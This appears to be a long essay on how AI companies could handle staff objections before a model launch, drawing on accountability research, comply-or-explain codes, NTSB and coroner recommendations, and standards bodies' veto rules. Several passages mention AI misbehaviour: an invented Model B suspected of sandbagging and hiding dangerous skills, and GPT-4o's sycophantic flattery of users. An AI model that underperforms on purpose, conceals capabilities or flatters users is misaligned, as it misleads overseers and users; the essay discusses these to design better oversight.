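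Professionals with expertise can also be swayed by their audience. *Do the Right Thing*, published in 1999, describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, using account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. In the same way, a product manager at an AI company might emphasise user growth and a safety researcher might emphasise signs of danger.

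A common response to this problem is to make the decision owner answer to two people who want different things, such as the chief executive and a safety lead. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green and colleagues, 2000) studied how people handle such conflicts. Some look for a complicated compromise, but others can pass the decision to someone else, put it off or leave the situation. The deadlines on a hold and the single signature on an override make it harder to avoid the decision in these ways.

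Accountability can also make people too cautious. Tetlock and Mellers, in a 2011 chapter for the US National Academies, list among its side effects avoiding ambiguity indiscriminately and being more easily swayed by specious reasoning and barely relevant information. Because an unquantified concern is ambiguous, a decision owner who must explain every launch may delay one over a vague worry that deserved little weight, which would mean more false alarms.

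Tetlock and Mellers call for controlled trials in real organisations. An AI company makes enough small release decisions to run one. It could randomly assign decision owners to write out both sides either before or after taking a position, then have a reviewer who doesn't know the order grade their reasons. After a year, it could also compare how often each group changed a launch and how often each had to roll one back.

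### When a leader needs other people's effort

The experiments concern a person who must explain a decision to an audience. Economists have studied a different restraint, a leader's dependence on the work of people who may disagree. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005; final version 2009) models this restraint.

In the model, a decision-maker picks a project and an implementer carries it out. Only the decision-maker sees evidence about which project is right. Each also has a favourite project, and their favourites may differ. The project succeeds only if it is the right one and the implementer works hard on it. The implementer works harder if he likes the project, and also if he believes it is right.

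To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose launching and waiting are equally likely to be right, and the leader's evidence is correct 70% of the time. She values a successful launch three times as much as a successful wait. The chance that her staff work hard equals the probability they assign to the project being right, or half that if they dislike the project. The table shows what she expects to gain when the evidence favours waiting, and how often projects succeed overall.

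| | Staff prefer to launch | Staff prefer to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected gain from launching anyway | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Leader's expected gain from waiting | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| What the leader does in general | Launches whatever the evidence | Follows the evidence |
| Overall chance of success | 25% | 37% |

If the staff share the leader's enthusiasm, she can ignore the evidence. Staff who prefer to wait would put so little work into a doubtful launch that she is better off waiting. When she does order a launch, they therefore know that the evidence probably supports it, and they put its chance of being right at 70%. Enthusiastic staff can put it only at 50%, because their leader would have launched whatever the evidence. Landier and colleagues find that some disagreement prevents bad decisions and makes the leader's orders more credible.

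But dissent also reduces effort, and sometimes it has no other effect. If the leader in the example valued a successful launch ten times as much as a successful wait, she would launch whatever her staff thought. Reluctant staff would then cut the chance of success from 25% to 12.5%. The same thing happens if she has her original preferences but her evidence is correct only 55% of the time. Reluctant staff can push a leader to follow good evidence, but they can't supply evidence she doesn't have. Dissent is therefore less likely to improve decisions about unquantified concerns, where the evidence is often weak.

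Data on real firms gives the theory some support. In *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues counted top executives as independent if they had joined the firm before its current chief executive took over. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable and had lower shareholder returns after large acquisitions, even after allowing for board independence. Independent executives may restrain the chief executive. But new chief executives may also replace more executives at firms that are already in trouble, which would produce part of the same pattern without any restraint.

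The theory fits an AI launch least well where it assumes that unconvinced staff can withhold effort. By the last week, most of the work is finished, and a handful of willing people can release the model. The tester who suspects sandbagging has already done the testing, so the leader loses little if the tester stops cooperating. Staff would have more influence months earlier, when the company still needs them to build the product, but they may not yet have a model to worry about.

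Withholding effort is also a dangerous form of protest, because users suffer if reluctant staff monitor a new model less carefully. A company can get some of the same restraint more safely by making the launch depend on work that an independent team must agree to do. In the invented override, Lind's team has to run disguised test questions every day. If Lind could refuse to do the monitoring until Duarte had properly answered the objection, Duarte would have to convince Lind before the launch. To keep this from becoming a veto, the company would have to set a deadline for Lind's refusal and let a more senior person make the decision once the deadline passed.

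## Does a duty to answer every concern change anything?

If Lind can refuse to monitor a model until Duarte has properly answered an objection, somebody has to decide what counts as a proper answer. British company boards, US transport agencies and English hospitals have had a duty to reply to recommendations they didn't want to follow. Some replied carefully, others copied a stock phrase, and many didn't reply.

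### Acknowledging, answering and explaining

A duty to acknowledge is the weakest version. The company tells the objector that it has received the concern and perhaps what stage the concern has reached. This is most of what SB 53's monthly updates require. When J. Osei reported that Model B might be underperforming on purpose, Duarte could have met this duty by writing "Thank you, the team is looking into this".

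Under a duty to answer with reasons, Duarte would have to say what the company will do about the concern and why. Duarte might answer, for example, "We will launch on 14 May because brief retraining raised the score by only three points." Osei could then check that reason and dispute it. But the launch could still go ahead as planned, just as American foreign policy usually continues unchanged after a diplomat gets a reply through the Dissent Channel.

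Comply or explain also changes the default. Osei would recommend a specific step, such as a week of disguised test questions before release, and the company would have to take it unless Duarte explained in writing why not. If Duarte launched without doing either, the company would be breaking its own rule. A reasoned override applies comply or explain to the whole launch, but a company could also apply it to smaller requests like this one.

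### Comply or explain in British companies

In 1992, after scandals at several large companies, a committee led by Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of practice for company boards. The London Stock Exchange then required listed companies to say in their annual reports whether they followed the code and to give reasons where they did not. Later codes kept this rule. The current UK Corporate Governance Code has 41 provisions, including one that a chair should not stay on the board for more than nine years.

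A company can satisfy the rule with a bad explanation. As Keay (2014) notes in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, no British regulator decides whether a company's reasons are good enough. Shareholders have to judge that themselves, and act if they are dissatisfied.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often used standard explanations. The 2005 working paper behind the article, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno), gives details for eight of the code's provisions. Companies gave no explanation for 17% of their departures, although the code required one. For most provisions, roughly two in every ten departures had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had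 a genuine one.

To count as genuine, an explanation had to include something specific to the company that a reader could verify. Reuters failed this test in 1999, when it wrote that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline passed in 2002 by explaining that giving its executive directors two years' notice, instead of the recommended one year, helped it protect its intellectual property and compete for executives around the world. The researchers did not assess whether such reasons made business sense, so even the figure of two in ten may be too high.

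They also found little sign that shareholders read the explanations. Companies tended to keep the same poor explanation year after year until they complied. The supermarket chain Morrison ignored six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, with little or no explanation. Its shareholders apparently did not object while the business was doing well. The shareholders began pressing for change in 2004, after Morrison had taken over a rival and issued a series of profit warnings. By September 2005 it had appointed five non-executives.

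The explanations did contain useful information. Shares in companies that complied, or gave specific reasons for not complying, returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies with vague or missing reasons. After adjusting for risk, the gap exceeded 12%, though the adjustment left out momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. A better explanation in an annual report can't be worth that much. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues read the gap as a sign that badly governed companies explain themselves badly, and that investors had not noticed. For an AI company, this suggests that an evasive reply to an objection may be a reason to examine the launch more closely.

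Later evidence is not much better. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compared the 350 largest listed companies in 2004/5 and 2011/12. The share that departed from the code fell from 75% to 47%, and the average explanation grew from 74 words to 87. But the share of explanations that were specific fell from 45% to 40%, and about a quarter of explanations in each period were missing or inadequate. No auditor raised a problem, though auditors only had to check that companies had disclosed certain departures, not review the reasons.

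The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, was more positive about the same period. Its *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) cites a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton, in which two thirds of the companies that departed from the code explained themselves in meaningful detail. The two studies used different standards, and "meaningful detail" is easier to provide than a specific and verifiable explanation.

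### When complying is easier than explaining

In the FRC's yearly sample of annual reports, the number of companies disclosing any departure from the code fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 25 in 2025 (*Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting*, 2025). The fall is a concern because the code assumes that not every provision will suit every company. According to the FRC (2026), companies, investors and advisers have come to treat departures with suspicion. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better.

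Some of those declarations are false. In *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), the FRC reports that several companies claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from at least one provision without disclosing it.

In *From principles to prosperity*, from Britain's Institute of Directors, a former investor at Standard Life Investments thinks comply or explain has passed its "sell-by date". Large index funds now own much of the market, but they hold shares in thousands of companies and cannot study each one's reasons. A company that departs from the code risks angry shareholders and bad press, so it has little to gain by explaining.

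However, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026) counted 39 companies out of 100 with at least one departure, up from 25. Companies may be using their freedom again, perhaps because the FRC has been encouraging them to. But this was also the first review under a revised code and the first to examine smaller companies separately, and those companies had slightly more departures. Explanations still varied in quality.

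An AI company could fail in either of the ways British companies have. If nobody reads the explanations, decision owners will write "we consider the current safeguards sufficient" and launch. But if every explanation gets its writer into trouble, they will grant any request rather than refuse one in writing. To avoid both failures, a company needs readers who will accept good reasons and reject bad ones.

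### The safety board's public grades

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent future ones, but cannot order anyone to act. The US Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must give detailed reasons for a refusal, and the board publishes the reply. The section sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

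The NTSB also asks companies, states and other organisations to reply to its recommendations within 90 days, or 30 for urgent ones. According to its guide *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it then writes back to say whether the reply is responsive. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists the public grades the board can give. If a recipient disagrees but the board still thinks the evidence is strong, the board can mark the response "unacceptable", keep the recommendation open and ask the recipient to think again. A recipient that never replies gets a separate grade. If the recipient convinces the board that the proposal wouldn't work or would create other problems, the board closes it as "reconsidered".

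That last grade gives the recipient a reason to argue properly, because the board can come to agree with a refusal. An AI company should want some of its objections to end this way too.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Another 1,143 were open in September 2025. The 82% seems to be a cumulative rate, since the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a figure between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Measured over almost sixty years, such a rate would barely change even if recipients had recently stopped cooperating. The results for 2025 alone are still good, with 67 recommendations closed as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

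The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a weaker record. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the board had either closed nearly a quarter of them with the FAA's response marked unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. The board had also graded the FAA's response unacceptable for about one in three of the 187 recommendations still open.

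Two cases show how much depends on what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asks for. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board, because a small lock ring was missing from its controls. The NTSB recommended changes to the maintenance instructions. The manufacturer rewrote its manual so that mechanics must replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part, and the NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026.

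An agency can answer a recommendation and still put off the decision. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, and six months later its chair issued a public statement (NTSB, 2026) about those that were still open. One issue was how many planes should land at Reagan each hour, which affects airlines, passengers and the airport's income. According to The Air Current, the FAA replied that it was evaluating the limit and would decide on any change after an analysis in 2027.

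Serious disagreements can now also reach the Department of Transportation's leadership. *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), an order that took effect in July, requires the department's agencies to meet the NTSB at least quarterly and to report any impasse. Under the law, the department has to say whether it will "refuse", but under the order its agencies "identify barriers", which are harder to argue with than a plain refusal.

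### Coroners and the Oversight Board

In England and Wales, a coroner who investigates a death and finds a danger that could kill others must report it to whoever has the power to act, often a hospital or a government department. The recipient has 56 days to say what it has done or will do, or why it plans to do nothing. The coroner can extend the deadline but cannot fine anyone for missing it, and has no role in checking whether the recipient keeps its promises.

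Many recipients appear not to reply. France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, studied 704 of these reports from 2013 to 2022. Of the 1,245 replies they expected, 51% were missing from the official website. Some organisations may have sent replies that were never published, so the true non-response rate is probably lower. Since 2025 the Chief Coroner has published a list of those who fail to respond, which makes not replying somewhat more embarrassing. There is no national figure for how often recipients do what a coroner's report calls for, and one would be hard to calculate because coroners describe a danger and generally leave the remedy to the recipient.

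Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020, reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about policy do not. Meta must publicly answer each recommendation within 60 days. The board then assesses what Meta has done, and one of its categories covers recommendations that Meta left out or reworded in its reply.

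By the board's count, Meta has implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations, but it has refused some important ones. In 2023 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but rejected the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

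| Duty | Deadline | Replies | Adoption | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommendations | 90 days, or 30 if urgent | The headline figures give no reply rate | 82% closed as acceptable since 1967 | A public grade |
| Coroners' reports | 56 days | About half of expected replies online, for deaths involving medicines | No national figure | A place on a public list, since 2025 |
| Oversight Board recommendations | 60 days | Meta usually replies, sometimes after an extension | About three-quarters implemented or in progress | Bad publicity |

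The deadlines are similar and none of the penalties is severe, so neither explains why the coroners' record looks so much worse. A likelier explanation is that the NTSB and the Oversight Board assess each reply and follow up, while a coroner's involvement largely ends with the report. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* also lists recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that the agency closed as unacceptable.

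However, three cases can't prove that grading makes the difference. The NTSB and the Oversight Board also deal with the same recipients repeatedly, whereas coroners write to many organisations, some of them only once. A recipient that expects more recommendations has more reason to answer each one well. Testers and product teams inside an AI company also deal with each other repeatedly, so the company should find it easier than a coroner to get replies.

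The adoption rates aren't a fair ranking either, because the NTSB counts completed work while the Oversight Board's figure includes work in progress. More importantly, anyone can raise an adoption rate by asking for less. Suppose a tester makes ten requests before a launch, nine for clearer wording in the user guide and one for a week's delay. If the company agrees to the nine and refuses the delay, the adoption rate is 90%, even though the company refused the most important request. If it praises teams for high adoption rates, testers will learn to make minor requests. A company should therefore list refusals of major requests separately, with the reasons.

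### Does answering everything cause paralysis?

US federal agencies have to answer far more objections than any AI company is likely to receive from its staff. Before an agency issues most binding rules, it must publish a draft and invite public comments. Courts require it to respond to the significant ones. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court described these as comments that raise points relevant to the decision and would require a change to the rule if accepted. The agency can answer similar comments together and need not reply to every letter.

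If an agency fails to answer a significant comment, a court may block its rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut ozone pollution that drifted across state borders. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but lower-court orders had kept it from taking effect in 12 of them. The justices voted five to four to suspend the plan while the lawsuit continued, because the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits still made sense with fewer states.

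Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought that commenters had barely raised this point and that the EPA's method for setting the limits didn't depend on the number of states. Her dissent shows why officials fear the duty, since they may have to guess which remark in thousands of pages a court will later think they should have answered.

Some legal scholars argue that this fear has badly slowed rulemaking, a problem they call ossification. In a well-known 1992 article, Thomas McGarity wrote that agencies spend years preparing for lawsuits or avoid making rules at all. Scholars often cite the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, as an example. In 2012 GAO found that the agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard since 1981, and gave demanding court review as one of several reasons.

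Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on much larger sets of rules. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they found that procedural requirements did not generally stop federal agencies from finishing rules, and were sometimes associated with faster completion. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they studied the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, when courts became much stricter. They found that the department kept issuing many rules fairly quickly, and concluded that ossification was neither a serious nor a widespread problem.

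Richard Pierce, a law professor, replied that the Interior Department was a poor test because most of its rules are minor. An agency can issue hundreds of uncontroversial rules on time while an important one is delayed for a decade. Counting finished rules also misses any that officials never proposed because they dreaded the process. Both sides could be right if a duty to answer is a small burden for routine decisions and a large one for a few contested ones.

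An AI company risks less than the EPA does when it answers an objection poorly. No judge will suspend its launch because a reply to an employee missed a point, and the company can correct the reply the next day. But agencies measure delay in months or years, so evidence that answering comments doesn't noticeably slow them down can't rule out a delay of a week. A week could matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors.

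### How a company could answer every concern

The time needed to answer every concern depends mainly on how many separate replies the company writes. Suppose staff record 300 concerns before a major launch. Spending two hours on each would take 600 hours. If the company instead spent two hours on each of the 20 significant concerns, sorted the other 280 into 15 groups, and spent one hour on each group, it would need 55 hours. A team could do that in a few days without moving the launch date.

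A significant concern about a launch would be one that, if correct, would change whether, when or how the company released the model. The objector wouldn't need proof. Osei's suspicion about Model B, based on six odd conversations, would qualify because a company would not knowingly release a model that was hiding dangerous skills.

Someone outside the launch team should sort the concerns into groups, since a product manager could bury an awkward concern among mild ones. Grouping can also reveal patterns. If six testers independently write that a chatbot feels "off", their concern is harder to dismiss than if only one does. Anyone whose concern was grouped should be able to say that the shared reply missed their point and ask for a separate one.

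The replies need a standard. In its guidance on departures from its code, the FRC asks companies to give, in plain language, the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and what they are doing about them, and how long the departure will last. This standard would need few changes to work for a launch. The reply "The safety team has reviewed this concern and is comfortable with the launch" would not meet it, because the same reply could answer any concern about any model. A good reply to Osei would name the check, its result and what it could have missed.

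Osei should be able to mark a reply as unresponsive, meaning that it doesn't address the objection. Disagreeing with the conclusion would not be enough. A grader outside the launch team would then have a day or two to decide between them, using a few grades like the NTSB's:

- **Accepted:** the company will do what the objector asked, or something else that meets the same worry.
- **Persuaded:** the company refused, and the objector or the grader now agrees with its reasons.
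- **Answered but disputed:** the reply addresses the objection, and the objector still disagrees.
- **Unresponsive:** the reply misses the point or is too vague to check.
- **No reply.**

An "answered but disputed" grade would fulfil the duty, so an objector who can never be satisfied could not use the duty to block a launch. The last two grades would leave the duty unmet. A company could require a responsive reply to every significant concern before the launch and allow a few more weeks for the rest. The 56 to 90 days that public bodies get would be too long for a model due out in ten days. The grader would also need a deadline, or the grading could become a hold with no end date.

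A duty to answer every concern probably would not have changed the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI could have told its testers that users in the A/B test liked the new model, and since the testers had not recorded a concern about flattery, a grader might well have accepted that answer. The duty works best when a concern is clear enough for someone to tell whether the reply addresses it.

AI makes it much easier both to raise objections and to answer them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and when Weiss asked people to distinguish them from human comments, they did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew the comments. Today's models write far better, and one employee could use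 them to produce fifty polished objections in an afternoon. A company can protect itself by answering each distinct argument once, however many messages repeat it.

Models make replies as easy to generate as objections, so a decision owner could send fluent, courteous answers to all 300 concerns without reading any of them. British companies' explanations grew longer and less specific well before these tools existed, so a grader should ignore length and polish and look for checkable facts specific to the launch. A model can reasonably help sort concerns or draft replies, but the decision owner should read and sign each answer to a significant concern. Model B should not draft the reply to someone who suspects it of deception.

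## What can be asked of an objector whose worry cannot yet be measured?

A duty to answer works only if somebody can tell whether the reply addresses the concern, and "it feels slightly off" is hard to address. A company could tell its testers to come back when they know what is wrong. Several organisations outside AI have a rule like that, and most would have turned away the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o.

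### Three kinds of worry

Some worries can be tested right away. If a tester thinks a new model is worse at arithmetic than the old one, a colleague can give both models the same thousand problems that afternoon.

Other worries need more time or better tools. A researcher needs days to check for sandbagging, and it could take months of use to show whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. A tester who feels that something is off but can't say what also needs time, because nobody can design a test without knowing what to look for.

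Finally, some worries cannot be settled by any observation. Suppose a tester who believes that a model has dangerous goals takes every bad test result as proof and every good one as a sign that the model is hiding its goals well. No result could make this tester less worried, so the claim is unfalsifiable.

Many vague concerns are unfalsifiable by a strict standard, but a tester can usually make them testable by saying how often the fault should appear. No number of good conversations could rule out the claim that "this model has a serious fault somewhere", though one terrible conversation would confirm it. If the tester expects the fault in at least one conversation in 100, then 300 conversations without it would count heavily against the claim, because a fault that common would fail to appear in that many conversations less than 5% of the time.

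The word "unfalsifiable" should therefore apply only to worries that nobody can make testable in this way. A manager can check by asking the tester what they would expect to see if the worry were right, and what would make it less pressing. Someone who has used a model for two days can reasonably answer "I don't know yet." If the tester says that nothing would, that is a reason not to hold the launch, because a hold is only useful if somebody might learn something during it. The worry could still be true, and the tester should get a reply.

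Many vague concerns come from people who are good at noticing faults but need longer to name them. OpenAI says its spot checkers have absorbed the Model Spec, its published principles for how models should behave, and that their work involves "judgment and taste". A spot checker may well notice that a model has departed from the principles before working out which one.

### What other organisations ask for

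Three organisations besides NASA have written down what an objection must contain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and any member of its steering group can block a draft by entering a position called DISCUSS. At the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers write free software, certain project members can veto a change to the code. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, sends formal objections to a council if its staff cannot resolve them.

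In 2020, NASA changed the name of its process from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent". Stephen Jurczyk, then its associate administrator, explained in a letter that the old name implied a dissent "could be based on something other than data" (NASA, 2020). The written standard had also become stricter. In a training presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), NASA asked for a sound rationale and ruled out "unyielding opposition". By 2020, it asked for a "clear and sound rationale" and ruled out "vague or unyielding opposition".

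The 2007 presentation also excluded mere preference, giving "The other alternative is better" as an example. The IETF does too. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces the IETF's official list of grounds for blocking a document, such as serious security holes or damage to the internet if many people used the standard. The listed grounds are only examples, but a firm rule bars directors from blocking a document over style or a preference between two sound designs.

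The IETF also wants a block to be actionable, meaning that somebody can do something to lift it. In guidance on its wiki, it asks directors for "clear and actionable" reasons and recommends that they suggest a fix. Brian Carpenter (2007) wrote on the IETF mailing list that this was "so obvious that we forgot to write it down". He added that the action need not change the draft, since a promise to cover the issue in another document had sometimes been enough. For an AI launch, a promise to monitor the model for a particular fault might likewise be enough.

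The Apache Software Foundation treats a veto of a code change as invalid unless the objector gives a technical justification. Nobody can override a justified veto, and it stands until the objector withdraws it. But nobody can veto a release, which is the decision most like an AI launch. A release needs at least three binding votes in favour and more votes for than against, and voting should generally stay open for at least 72 hours.

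These organisations differ over who must find the evidence. The W3C guide warns objectors who say only that something is "bad for privacy" not to expect the council to do the research for them. It gives practical reasons, including speed and the council's workload. But the council should not dismiss an objection only because it lacks "incontrovertible proof", and may investigate if it sees potential merit. Hyde and colleagues call NASA's process "data-driven", but they make the Technical Authority responsible for seeing that the necessary data are collected once somebody has filed a dissent.

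### How objections end

A director's block at the IETF can take weeks or months to resolve, and according to the wiki, some drafts stall indefinitely. Under a procedure in place since late 2008, the steering group approves a blocked document if it comes back to a second meeting with enough votes in favour and no other director supports the block.

In RFC 7282, a 2014 document about reaching agreement in the Internet Engineering Task Force, Resnick writes that rough consensus requires people to address every issue but "not necessarily" to accommodate it.

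W3C staff have 90 days to investigate an objection and try to settle it before the council takes over. Sometimes the parties agree sooner. According to W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023), Google withdrew its objection to a working group's plans after the two sides found a solution. Other cases take much longer. Le Hégaret (2025) announced in May that the council had overruled an objection to a set of privacy principles, eight months after a member filed it. One of the member's complaints was that the principles were vague.

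An objection can also lead to a better rule even when the decision was sound. In a dispute over a standard for digital credentials, W3C (2026) reported that staff had correctly applied the guidance on citing outside documents, but the council still recommended clarifying it. W3C (2025) has added a stage for refining a new group's charter, partly so that people can fix small problems before anyone files a formal objection.

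None of this shows how often objectors are right. NASA said in 2007 that it had "numerous examples" of dissents that improved safety and mission success, but the two cases its presentation described were the Challenger and Columbia accidents, in which dissenting views did not reach the right people. In his letter, Jurczyk told every NASA centre to keep a list of its dissents and their outcomes. An AI company should keep a similar list and count the outcomes.

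### "It feels slightly off" under these rules

| Organisation | What an objection needs | Time limits | What would happen to "it feels slightly off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | A clear and sound rationale, with data | A "timely" review, with no set number of days | Too vague for a Formal Dissent |
| IETF | A serious, actionable problem | None for a block; one meeting cycle for a deferral | Too vague for a block, but a director could defer the decision |
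| Apache | A technical justification | At least 72 hours for a vote; none for a veto | Invalid as a veto, and nobody can veto a release anyway |
| W3C | A convincing case, though not proof | 90 days for staff to investigate and mediate | Probably overruled, unless the council chose to investigate |

The IETF's ban on objections to style would have been particularly unhelpful at OpenAI, where some testers were worried about GPT-4o's tone and style. An awkward sentence rarely stops a computer from following a technical standard, but a chatbot's tone is part of the product, and GPT-4o's fault showed in its tone. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the testers had a written ground for objecting, but they needed help to connect their feeling to that rule.

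These rules make more sense for standards, where they originated, than for AI models. Someone reviewing a standard can reread a fixed text and point to the faulty sentence, and a working group has usually spent a long time on that text by the final review. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and its fault may be a pattern that no single answer reveals.

The IETF tells a director who thinks something is wrong, but can't yet say what, to choose DEFER instead of DISCUSS. Under the rules published by its steering group, the IESG (2025), a deferral postpones the decision until the next meeting, and a second requires the chair's consent and very unusual circumstances. Under Nottingham's text, a director who still has only a hunch after one deferral should enter "No Objection", so in effect the hold is short and expires in favour of publication.

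In practice, the two positions are less distinct. IETF's *Handling IESG ballot positions* describes "discuss discusses", in which a director suspects that something important is wrong, but thinks there may be a good reason for it and wants to talk. Apache also lets voters record a hunch without blocking anything. A vote of −0.5 can mean that the voter dislikes an idea but cannot rationally justify the feeling.

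An AI company could similarly ask very little of an objector before a short hold and much more before a long one. A short hold can be worthwhile even if most hunches are wrong.

### Turning a hunch into a test

In an invented example, T. Haddad has spent two days with a new version of a chatbot and reports that it feels slightly off. The company asks Haddad for ten transcripts in which the model seemed off and a sentence on what might be wrong, even if it's a guess. In return, it gives Haddad four working days and the help of S. Kim, a colleague who does not work on the launch.

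Haddad's first guess is that the model is "too keen". Kim reads the transcripts and asks what a better reply would have been. In six of the ten, the user described a plan with an obvious flaw and the model praised it. By the end of the first day they have a more specific claim, that the new model approves of users' bad plans more readily than the old one does.

The ten transcripts can't test this claim, because Haddad picked them for seeming off. On the second day, Kim writes 200 new messages from imaginary users with flawed plans, and both models answer every one. On the third day, three colleagues from outside the launch team read the 200 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote which. For each pair, each reader chooses the reply that is more approving than the facts justify, and the majority decides. At two minutes a pair, each reader needs less than seven hours.

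The wording of the question matters. If Kim asked the readers which reply they preferred, they might choose the flattering one, as OpenAI's users seem to have done.

Before anyone sees the results, Haddad, Kim and the decision owner agree on what each outcome will mean. The last two columns give the approximate chance of each outcome if the models are equally flattering, and if the new model is bad enough that readers would pick it 65% of the time.

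| Pairs in which readers pick the new model | What happens | If the models are equal | If the new model is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 or fewer | The hold ends and Haddad gets a written answer | 93% | Less than 1% |
| 111 to 119 | One extension, to test 200 more pairs | 7% | 6% |
| 120 or more | The hold continues until someone fixes the fault or signs an override | Less than 1% | 94% |

After an extension, 225 or more out of 400 would count as confirmation, and anything less would end the hold. The test is good at finding a large difference, but if readers would pick the new model only 55% of the time, the first round would end the hold about half the time. A company that wants to detect a difference that small needs more pairs.

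A single dangerous reply may not show up in an average, so the readers also flag anything that could get someone hurt, such as encouragement to stop taking medication. One confirmed case extends the hold, whatever the count. If the old model gives equally dangerous advice, the fault is in a product people already use. The IETF would not let a director block an update over a fault in the existing standard, and would say to fix the standard itself. An AI company could reasonably launch the update too, provided it also started work on the fault.

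The choice of old model matters too. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was already somewhat sycophantic, so a comparison with it would have understated the problem. Kim could add replies written by people or by a model several versions back.

If Haddad and Kim cannot put the problem into words, they can still test whether the feeling responds to anything real. Kim gives Haddad 40 unlabelled pairs of replies, one from each model, and asks which reply in each pair feels off. If Haddad picks the new model 28 or more times, which would happen less than 1% of the time by guessing, a second tester who has not heard about the concern tries a fresh set. If that tester also keeps picking the new model, the company extends the hold to find out why. If Haddad picks the new model close to 20 times, the feeling probably came from knowing which model was new, and the hold ends.

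The second tester is there because Haddad might be reacting to something harmless, such as shorter sentences. A hunch can therefore be tested and found wrong even if nobody can put it into words.

Nobody can know whether this procedure would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. But if one of the people at OpenAI already discussing sycophancy had read ten transcripts, there is a good chance they would have recognised the problem.

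### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is thin, whoever has to prove their case usually loses. Thiokol's engineers normally had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but the company's head of engineering later testified that, on the night before the Challenger launch, he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that it would not work.

The W3C has a reasonable case for placing the burden on objectors, because they are usually challenging a decision that a whole group has examined and agreed on. A product team with a launch date has not gone through a comparable process. The team also has the model, the computing power and most of the staff, while the tester who objects may have only a few spare hours.

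Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a system safe should also say what would show that it is unsafe. This puts the same demand on the decision owner as on Haddad. Tests that find nothing are reassuring only if they could have found the fault. If the decision owner cannot describe any result that would have stopped the launch, the claim that the system is safe is unfalsifiable too.

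No launch could meet this demand if it had no limit. Three hundred clean conversations are reasonable evidence that a fault appears less than once in 100. For the same evidence about a fault rate of one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean conversations, and they would have to resemble what real users say. The tests would still cover only faults that somebody had thought to look for, and an objector can always think of another. Nottingham's text calls review "potentially an endless process" and therefore stops directors from raising new issues about unchanged passages they have already reviewed.

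That last rule is too strict for AI models, because a tester may discover a serious fault in an unchanged model by using it for longer. But some limit is necessary, because an objector could otherwise demand proof that nothing will ever go wrong, which no evidence could provide.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a way to set the limit by distinguishing checking a system, which can end because people specify the check in advance, from understanding it, which may never end. They compare checking to medical trials, in which researchers define a pass beforehand. Their rule for moving to the next step could also let a company explicitly accept certain doubts instead of resolving them.

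In the invented example, the decision owner claims only that readers will pick the new model in fewer than 120 of the 200 pairs. This claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and the company can check it in a few days. The check leaves many other dangers untested, and the decision owner should say so.

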